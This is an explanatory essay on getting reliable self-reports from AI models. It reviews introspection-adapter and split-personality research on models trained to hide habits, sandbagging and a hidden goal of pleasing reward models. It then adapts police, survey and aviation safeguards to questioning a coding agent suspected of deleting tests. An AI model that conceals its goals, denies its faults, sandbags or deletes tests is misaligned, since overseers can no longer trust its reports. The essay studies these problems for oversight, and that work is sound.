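A habit learned in training is harder for a model to report than an aim in its prompt, because the model has no text to read it from. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model, to make each copy describe its own habit.

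The second stage of this training is itself a form of preference training. The adapter writes several reports, another model scores them against the known habit, and the adapter learns to favour the accurate ones. Ordinary raters of self-reports lack the facts to check them this way. Adding this stage made the adapter report hidden habits more often, for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

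The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models that others had trained to behave in a concerning way and deny it. An AI investigator using the adapter made ten guesses about each model's behavior, and one of them was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, a replica of the model with the hidden goal reported 16 of the 52 habits, up from 2 without it. The model never reported the goal behind all of these habits, which was to please reward models.

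Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter produces many false admissions. When they attached it to the original Llama, which had none of the planted habits, the model often described habits from the training set. With the adapter, models that didn't sandbag also reported some form of sandbagging in 15.8% of responses, compared with 33.0% for two models that did.

An outside test found much the same problem. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the adapter method on eight versions of a smaller Qwen model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. In 59% of all responses, the adapter named a behaviour that the model didn't have. It always detected a habit of inserting French phrases into English replies, but never a habit of replying entirely in French. For the model that replied in French, at least 99% of the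 responses confidently described something else.

The version without a hidden behaviour is the most relevant to false admissions. Its only distinctive trait was a mild tendency to give thorough answers. It mentioned this tendency in 55% of its answers without the adapter but only 36% with it, and most of its wrong answers with the adapter described quirks it didn't have. Training meant to draw out the truth made this model's self-reports less accurate.

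Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model, using the data that model learned from. This cut the share of responses with invented behaviours from 59% to 29%, although the improvement was smaller when other raters labelled the responses. There is also good evidence that these reports depend on what the model has learned. The model that replied in French rarely gave correct reports until it had picked up the habit, and then gave them for more than half the questions.

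Their training examples begin the model's reply with phrases like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which presuppose that there is something to admit. Li and colleagues' balanced examples avoid this. A natural next experiment would use a mixture of flawed and unflawed models, with "nothing unusual" as the right answer for the unflawed ones.

Developers could also train a model on records of its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that this can improve the model's predictions about the behaviour in the records, but also changes that behaviour. An agent trained on last month's logs might learn to say that it skips tests one time in ten, but the training might also make it skip them more or less often. Developers would have to measure its behaviour again before they could trust the report. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general,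 but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

### A reporter that cannot change the answer

Wang and colleagues gave a model a separate honest mode, which a marker in the prompt switched on. It worked no better than ordinary honesty training, and the model sometimes still lied in that mode. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) separates reporting from answering more strictly. Its reporting adapter stays off while the model writes its answer, then switches on to review it. The main model never receives the review, so developers can train the adapter to be as critical as they like without affecting the model's work.

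They tested this on a replica of the model with the hidden goal, using equal numbers of responses with and without the trained biases.

| Reviewer | Biased responses it flagged | Clean responses it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Earlier researchers had invented the biases, so the ordinary Llama had no knowledge of them and must have relied on visible oddities in the responses. The adapter's much higher score suggests that it drew on something the model had learned. The figures are somewhat inflated because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four wordings of the review request for each version and reported the best. If only 2% of responses were biased, about 70% of the adapter's flags would be wrong.

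This looks far better than the 36% in Anthropic's comparison, but Dietz and colleagues' adapter had to judge a particular response, whereas Anthropic's model had to answer open questions about its goals. Recognising a fault in a given response is probably easier for a model than describing its own motives.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews used to train the adapter and decided whether each response passed. It had more information than an ordinary rater because it saw how the model answered the same request with and without a prompt that encouraged bad behaviour. But it couldn't see what the model had been "thinking", which Dietz and colleagues call the core challenge. If the reviews describe faults the model didn't have, the adapter learns to make false admissions. The researchers tried to prevent this by discarding doubtful cases.

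If a developer trained the coding agent this way, the command log could supply labels for the agent's reports of what it did, but not for its reports of why. For the reasons, the outside model would have to pick the explanation that seemed most likely, and the adapter would learn to give explanations that seem likely.

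## Which safeguards from other fields carry over

Police officers, survey researchers and aviation regulators depend on reports about things they did not see, and they have developed safeguards against misreporting. Some of these could help anyone who questions a language model, but each addresses a particular cause of error, which models may not share. For example, letting a suspect sleep makes them harder to pressure into a false confession, but an overnight break doesn't change the conversation a coding agent resumes from.

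Safeguards against the questioner's mistakes carry over most easily, because they require few assumptions about the one answering. A programmer who has already decided that the agent deleted a test may ask leading questions and misread the replies, whatever is happening inside the agent.

### Accusing a suspect or asking for an account

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes the Reid technique as having two stages. The investigator first asks 15 to 20 questions and looks for supposed signs of lying, such as slouching or looking away. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows. The investigator declares the suspect guilty, rejects denials, may present real or invented evidence, and offers sympathetic excuses for the crime. The investigator then gives the suspect a choice between two admissions, for example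 to a cold-blooded killing or to an accident.

The first stage doesn't work well. People can tell lies from truth about 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and training doesn't reliably help. Some innocent people therefore reach the second stage, where the investigator already presumes guilt. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which questioners who expected a guilty suspect asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. This made suspects sound defensive, and people who later heard the tapes judged them guilty even when they were innocent. John Reid, who developed the technique, made his name by getting Darrel Parker to confess to murdering his wife, but The Intercept reports that Parker was innocent and later won a $500,000 settlement.

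British police introduced the PEACE method in 1992, after several notorious wrongful convictions. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer explains how the interview will work, asks for a full account, and tests it against what the police know or can find out. Interviewers can be persistent and needn't accept the first answer, but they start with an open mind. Schell-Leugers (2026) describes a confession as "a valuable outcome but not a primary goal".

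The Méndez Principles, which an international group of experts published in 2021, recommend a similar approach worldwide. Named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture, they combine rapport-based interviewing with legal protections such as access to a lawyer. Those protections exist partly because coercion would wrong the person being questioned even if it produced accurate answers, but the case for using the interviewing methods with models rests only on accuracy.

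### How well the two approaches work

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 laboratory experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty. It compared accusatorial methods such as Reid, information-gathering methods such as PEACE, and direct questioning, meaning just asking people whether they did it or asking them to sign a confession.

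Accusation multiplied the odds of a false confession by 3.0 compared with direct questioning and by 4.4 compared with information-gathering. Information-gathering multiplied the odds of a true confession by 2.4 compared with direct questioning. The table applies the review's estimates to an invented group with equal numbers of guilty and innocent people. It assumes that direct questioning gets confessions from 50% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent.

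| Approach | Guilty people who confess | Innocent people who confess | Share of confessions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 50% | 20% | 71% |
| Information-gathering | 71% | 15% | 83% |
| Accusation | 57% | 43% | 57% |

The differences between 15% and 20% and between 57% and 71% aren't statistically significant in the underlying data. The review's plain-language summary says that information-gathering reduces false confessions compared with direct questioning, but the data don't establish this. The evidence that accusation produces more false confessions is much stronger. Schell-Leugers cites a 2014 meta-analysis that reached the same conclusion, though it also found that both methods produce more true confessions than direct questioning.

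Most of the participants were American students, and none of them risked prison. Catlin and colleagues rate the evidence on false confessions as moderately certain and warn that journals may have favoured positive results. Their review also isn't fully independent of the one by Kassin and colleagues, because Christian Meissner and Allison Redlich helped write both. Still, some practitioners have reached the same view. Wicklander-Zulawski, a large American interrogation training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions.

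### Neutral questions without warmth

A programmer who asks an agent, "Why did you delete the leap-year test?" assumes that the agent deleted it. Asking "Did you delete it on purpose or by accident?" is like the final choice in the Reid technique, because both answers are admissions. A programmer following PEACE would ask, "What changes did you make to the test folder, and how do you know?"

The neutral question should help, though for a different reason than in a police station. Suspects confess partly to escape a stressful situation, whereas a model may have learned to agree with whatever the user suggests, and the neutral question contains no suggestion. It won't remove every false admission, since Llama 3.3 made many when asked plain yes-or-no questions with no accuser.

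Rapport is harder to carry over. It encourages people to cooperate and share information, but a model answers without that encouragement, and a friendly tone may change what it reports. In the therapy experiments by Khadangi and colleagues, warm therapists obtained reports of severe symptoms that neutral ones did not. Rapport has a risk even with people. Kassin and colleagues cite a study in which minimisation (playing down an offence or offering excuses for it) was especially effective at producing confessions once the interviewer had built rapport. A programmer who writes "Don't worry, anyone could have deleted it by mistake" is both friendly and minimising. A polite, neutral tone seems safer until someone has tested the alternatives.

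The comparison between Reid and PEACE has only been proposed for models. Heaton's informal trial used Reid tactics on one chatbot, with no neutral interview for comparison. A proper test would randomly assign agents with recorded actions to an accusatory or a neutral interview and count both true and false admissions.

Heaton suggested to The Intercept that a model could question itself repeatedly to produce as many confessions as possible, accurate or not. He suspects it would reinvent something like the Reid technique. Developers could run the same experiment but reward the questioning model for answers that match a log. It might then find wordings that get accurate answers from models and that aren't in any police manual.

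### False evidence

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) is the classic study of false evidence. The experimenter warned students not to press a particular key during a reaction-time task on a computer. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All of them were innocent, and at first they denied it. In some sessions, someone working for the experimenter claimed to have seen the student press the key. This raised the share who signed a confession from 48% to 94%, according to Kassin and colleagues.

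The speed of the task mattered too. Students who worked fast and faced the false witness were more likely to sign, to believe they were guilty, and to invent memories of how they had done it than students who worked slowly with no witness. Someone typing quickly has only a vague memory of each keystroke, so a witness's word has more influence.

A coding agent whose early commands have dropped out of its context resembles the fast typist. If the same mechanism applies, a claim such as "my colleague watched you delete it" should have the most effect on agents that can no longer see their log. Researchers could test this by showing the log to half of a set of innocent agents, then telling half of those with the log and half of those without it about an imaginary witness. CAVE-Bench complicates the prediction, because its agents were slightly worse at using the evidence to reject false blame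 when they had just done the disputed work themselves.

The case for banning false-evidence ploys against people is strong. In Catlin and colleagues' more detailed analysis, tactics based on evidence ploys roughly tripled the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning. They also lowered the odds of a true confession by about 63% compared with information-gathering, so they didn't help catch the guilty either. The researchers urge caution about this analysis because the direct and indirect comparisons didn't fully agree. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, participants saw doctored video of themselves stealing from the bank in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had done it.

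Developers could ban invented evidence from real investigations without losing anything, because a questioner who has genuine evidence doesn't need to invent any. They would still need false claims in tests, since the only way to measure how often an agent accepts false blame is to blame it falsely. The ban should therefore cover any interview whose answers will count as evidence of what the agent did. Even in tests, frequent deception could cause problems, because models learn from published text, and a model that has read about many invented accusations may treat a real one as another test.

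A milder tactic, the bluff, also needs care. The questioner mentions evidence that would settle the matter, without saying what it shows. Innocent students confessed more often when told that the computer had recorded their keystrokes, even though such a bluff should worry only the guilty. They seem to have felt safe signing a confession because they expected the recording to clear them later. Telling an agent "I'm going to check the log" could have a similar effect, or it could make the agent more careful, so nobody should assume without testing that it works as an honesty prompt.

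### Limits on length and rest

Most police interviews last between half an hour and two hours. Kassin and colleagues report that, among 125 proven false confessions from the United States, the interrogations whose length was recorded lasted 16.3 hours on average. Long questioning isolates people and deprives them of sleep, which weakens their judgement and makes them more suggestible. In a version of the computer-crash experiment, participants who reported feeling very sleepy had 4.5 times the odds of confessing. Police in England and Wales must allow a suspect eight continuous hours of rest in any 24-hour period.

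Long conversations can cause problems comparable to those caused by fatigue, even though a model doesn't get tired. The record of what the agent did may drop out of its context, or a program may replace it with a short summary to save space. Meanwhile, accusations accumulate in the part the agent can still read. After a long argument, an agent's context may contain 30 messages saying that it deleted the test and none of the commands that would show it didn't.

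The evidence that a conversation's length matters in itself is weak. ChatGPT 3.5 accepted more false statements as Rodriguez and colleagues repeated them, but their experiment didn't test the effect of length alone.

Rest would do nothing about either cause, because a pause leaves the text unchanged. The equivalent is to limit how many times a questioner can repeat an accusation, then start a fresh conversation that includes the original log. Several of Rodriguez and colleagues' models corrected all their errors in a new conversation, but those errors concerned general knowledge. When the questions are about an agent's own work, a fresh conversation helps only if it includes the log.

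### Recording the questions as well as the answers

Kassin and colleagues' first recommendation is that the police record every interview in full. A recording discourages improper tactics and lets a court see where the details of a confession came from. In one of their field studies, 61 police investigators questioned suspects in a staged crime, and those who knew about the camera used less minimisation. In another, the police's written reports often left out tactics that hidden recordings had captured, and people who read the reports instead of transcripts were more likely to judge innocent suspects guilty. Recording doesn't seem to silence suspects. Researchers told some of 122 real suspects about the camera, and none of those suspects refused to continue. They also talked as much as the suspects who weren't told.

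The reasons for recording concern the questioner's conduct and memory, so they apply fully when the subject is a model. Recording an agent is easy, but saving only its final answer or the visible chat isn't enough. The record should include the developer's hidden instructions, the agent's tool commands and their results, any summaries that replaced earlier text, and the model's version and settings. Without the full exchange, nobody can tell whether a confession came from the model or from a draft the questioner wrote, which is the difficulty with Heaton's trial.

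People who see only the suspect in a filmed interrogation judge it less coercive than people who also see the interrogator, so Kassin and colleagues recommend filming both equally. A screenshot that shows only an agent's apology similarly leaves out what prompted it, so published examples of model confessions should include the message just before the confession.

Researchers already use full records to study models, and much of the evidence on models' false reports about their work depends on these records. The separate claim that people behave better when their questioning of a model is recorded rests, so far, on the police studies.

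### Details that only the culprit would know

Some people confess to famous crimes without any pressure. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. Police therefore keep some facts of a crime secret so they can check whether someone who confesses knows them. The Reid firm also recommends this.

The safeguard fails if the police reveal the facts to the suspect. Kassin and colleagues report that 62 of 66 people who falsely confessed and were later cleared by DNA evidence had given accurate details that the public didn't know. Some had picked them up from witnesses or the news, but others learned them from the police, often through leading questions or photographs of the scene. James Trainum, a retired detective, found out only from an old recording that he had shown a suspect evidence that she then included in her confession.

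A language model is at least as likely as a person to reuse details from a question, because it generates text by continuing from its input. If a programmer asks a coding agent, "Did you delete test_leap_year at 14:12?", the agent can repeat the name and the time in a convincing confession. The programmer should instead ask what changed and let the agent name the file, the command and anything else the command affected.

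An agent can give the right details without remembering them, either by looking them up in the project's history, if it can open it, or by guessing. In a folder with 12 tests, a random guess would name the missing one about 8% of the time, but an agent that has been fixing dates would probably guess the leap-year test. Details that nobody would predict are better to ask about, such as an unrelated data file that the same command removed. A wrong answer doesn't clear the agent, because it may have deleted the test and since lost the record of doing so.

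Police interviewers also use secrecy to catch lies, asking for an account before revealing their evidence. Guilty suspects often contradict evidence they don't know about. Across ten experiments, late disclosure increased such contradictions among guilty people by 0.70 standard deviations and made almost no difference among the innocent. Asking the agent for its account before showing it the log is worthwhile for the same reason. But an innocent person usually remembers where they were, whereas an innocent agent may fill a gap in its context with a plausible story. A contradiction therefore shows that the agent's report is unreliable, but not that the agent is hiding something.

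Some other police techniques seem unlikely to transfer at all. Lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth, so interviewers may ask for a story in reverse order, which is harder for liars. A model that writes fluent fiction on request may produce a false account in reverse as easily as a true one.

Withholding details has so far only been proposed as a safeguard for agents' reports of their own actions. The introspection experiments apply a related idea by testing whether a model can name a planted state that the question doesn't mention.

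### Corroboration that the admission hasn't influenced

A confession should start a search for further evidence, but the police often stop looking once they have one. A confession can also change how people interpret other evidence. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, participants had been with a woman at the time of a supposed theft next door. 95% continued to vouch for her when told that she had denied the theft, but only 45% did when told that she had confessed. In another study, polygraph examiners saw more signs of lying in the same charts when they believed that the suspect had confessed.

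A confession may have influenced the evidence that appears to corroborate it. Kassin and colleagues recommend not telling witnesses and forensic examiners about a confession until they have given their own judgements.

This bias arises in whoever reads the evidence, so it should also affect people who read agents' logs. A command that tidied up several files looks more suspicious once the reader has seen the agent apologize for deleting a test. A language model reading the log could have the same weakness, particularly if the apology is in its prompt. To avoid this, one reader can write down what the log shows before seeing the agent's statement, and someone else can compare the two. Comparing reports with logs has worked well in studies of coding agents, but those studies didn't measure how much the report influenced the reader. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of readers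 the same log, with a false admission attached for only one group.

Kassin and colleagues also want the police to have evidence against a suspect before they interrogate. A similar rule would make a model's admissions more reliable. In the earlier example, where the agent accepted 20% of false accusations, only 8.4% of its admissions were true because real violations were so rare. Suppose the developer instead questions the agent only about runs that a program has flagged for suspicious commands, and the agent broke the rule in half of these. If the agent answers as before, 82% of its admissions will be true. The agent is no more honest in this case, but it is questioned about fewer runs in which it followed the rule.

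### Asking about things that don't exist

Survey researchers have long known that people give opinions about things they have never heard of. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Later researchers added invented names and terms to lists of real ones to measure how readily people claim knowledge they don't have. Someone who claims to recognise many of the invented items probably overstates their familiarity with the real ones too.

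People may claim to know about something that doesn't exist because they want to look informed, or because the question implies that it exists and they guess from its name. The second cause clearly could apply to models. A programmer could ask a coding agent whether it ran the "calendar safety check" when the project has no such check. If the agent says yes, its claim to have run the real tests deserves less trust.

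One safeguard is to ask questions whose right answer is no and measure how often the model says yes. Researchers have tested it on models more thoroughly than any other safeguard here, although they didn't borrow it from surveys. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about hidden habits that nobody had trained into them, Mao and colleagues blamed agents for failures the agents hadn't caused, and introspection researchers ask models about planted states in trials where they planted nothing.

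The questioner must also ask about real actions, to catch a model that denies everything. The invented actions should be as believable as the real ones, because a model that rejects an absurd accusation may still accept a plausible one.

### Randomised response

Surveys have another method for embarrassing questions. In a common version of randomised response, an idea that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they say "yes" whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but researchers can still estimate the share of people who did the embarrassing thing:

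**share who did it = 2 × share who say yes − 1**

In a randomised response survey, each person privately flips a coin, then says yes if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% came from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of people had done what the question asked about. A 2005 meta-analysis by Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that randomised response got closer to the truth than ordinary questioning, but many people still denied what they had done.

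Randomised response reduces people's fear of exposure by using a coin toss to decide whether they answer truthfully or give a set reply, so that no one else can tell which they did. A model that denies faults because its training penalised admissions may have no such fear. It would also have little privacy if a program tossed the coin and put the result in the prompt, because anyone with the log could match the result to the answer. The model could imagine the toss instead, but that toss may not be fair.

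Even a small bias in the imaginary coin would ruin the estimate. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of its runs and follows the instructions perfectly, except that its coin comes up heads 55% of the time. It will say yes in 55.9% of runs, and the formula will give an estimated rule-breaking rate of 11.8%. Even with a fair coin, an estimate from 1,000 runs would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the 2% rate itself.

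Instructing a model to use randomised response might make admissions more common, because it gives the model an acceptable reason to write "yes". But it could do so for models that haven't misbehaved as well as those that have. Randomised response is a weak safeguard for models, and a developer who has logs would learn more by checking a random sample of the logs.

### Immunity for those who report themselves

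Pilots who make mistakes have a reason to keep quiet, since the regulator could fine them or suspend their licence. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it doesn't apply to pilots the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

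The system has collected a very large number of reports and gives investigators information about near-misses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. How much the immunity contributes is harder to determine, because no comparison group of pilots works without it. The reports also can't be used to calculate how common an error is, because pilots choose what to report.

Models respond to rewards and penalties during training, so safeguards that rely on incentives can carry over if developers score an agent's report separately from its work. OpenAI researchers tested this approach in 2025 by training a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer and rewarding the confession only for honesty.

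The immunity has to be built into the scoring, though, not just stated in the question. Telling a trained agent "you won't be punished if you admit it" changes no score, and it closely resembles the offers of leniency that interrogators use. In Catlin and colleagues' review, the odds of a false confession were about four times as high under minimisation as under information-gathering. Immunity is a safeguard during training, but promising it during questioning may produce false admissions.

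The limits on aviation's immunity are harder to copy. They stop pilots from breaking rules freely and then reporting themselves. During training, an agent may attempt the same kind of task thousands of times, so an exception for a rare, inadvertent mistake makes little sense. If immunity covered every attempt, the agent could learn that breaking a rule and admitting it earns more reward than following the rule. Developers would have to penalise violations they found independently in the logs, whether or not the agent had reported them. That weakens the immunity, because it gives the agent little incentive to report if developers will find every violation anyway.

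In aviation, NASA receives safety reports while a separate regulator enforces the rules. A developer could likewise let one team study agents' admissions and bar the team that scores the agents' work from using them. This is a proposal, and it would depend on the company keeping to it under commercial pressure.

### Questioning the agent about a deleted test

Suppose the programmer notices that the leap-year test is missing. The coding agent and a colleague both worked on the project that afternoon, so either could have deleted it. An interview using the more promising safeguards might go like this.

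1. **Save everything.** Before asking anything, the programmer copies the project, its history, the command log and the agent's full conversation. Each round of questions will start from a separate copy of that conversation, so that one question can't influence the answer to another.
2. **Have someone else read the log.** A second person works out what happened to the test and writes it down. They don't see the agent's answers, and the programmer doesn't see their conclusion yet.
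3. **Ask an open question.** The programmer writes, "List the changes you made to the test folder. For each one, say what shows that you made it. If you can't tell, say so." The message doesn't mention the missing test.
4. **Ask for details.** If the agent mentions deleting a file, the programmer asks which file, which command it used and what else the command changed, without suggesting any of the answers.
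5. **Make the accusation and an invented one.** In some copies, the programmer writes, "You deleted the leap-year test, didn't you?" In others, the accusation is about a "week-number test" that never existed.
6. **Compare the answers with the record.** The programmer now reads the second person's conclusion and marks each of the agent's claims as supported, contradicted or impossible to check.

The invented accusation should be about as hard to disprove as the real one, so it concerns a test that never existed. If the programmer accused the agent of deleting a currency test that was still in the folder, the agent could refute the claim by looking there. A week-number test is missing from the folder, as it would be if someone had deleted it, so the agent has to check its log or say that it can't tell.

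Suppose the agent admits to deleting the leap-year test, and checks on earlier runs show that it admits 90% of its real deletions. Before the interview, the programmer thought the agent and the colleague were equally likely to be responsible. If the agent accepts the invented accusation in 12 of 20 copies, its admission raises the probability that it deleted the test only from 50% to 60%. If it accepts the accusation in just 1 of 20, the probability rises to about 95%. But 20 copies is a small sample, and the true acceptance rate in the second case could plausibly be as high as 25%, which would lower the probability to 78%.

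The log is much better evidence than any of this. If it shows the agent running the command that deleted the file, the programmer knows the agent did it, whatever the agent says. The interview still helps the programmer judge how far to trust the agent about things the log can't settle. If the agent says it can't remember a rule, the programmer has some reason to believe it if it gave a correct open account and rejected the invented accusation, but not if it described deleting a week-number test.

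The agent may also say that it deleted the test because the test looked like a duplicate. The programmer can't confirm that reason from the log, so they would have to remove the similar test from the saved project and rerun the task, as with the calendar file.

Afterwards, the programmer should discard the copies that received accusations and return to the original conversation for further work. CAVE-Bench found that some agents that rejected false blame then damaged the work they had just defended. Researchers have tested the comparison with logs and the invented accusations separately on models, but the full interview is still a proposal. It would be fairly easy to try on agents whose actions are already logged.
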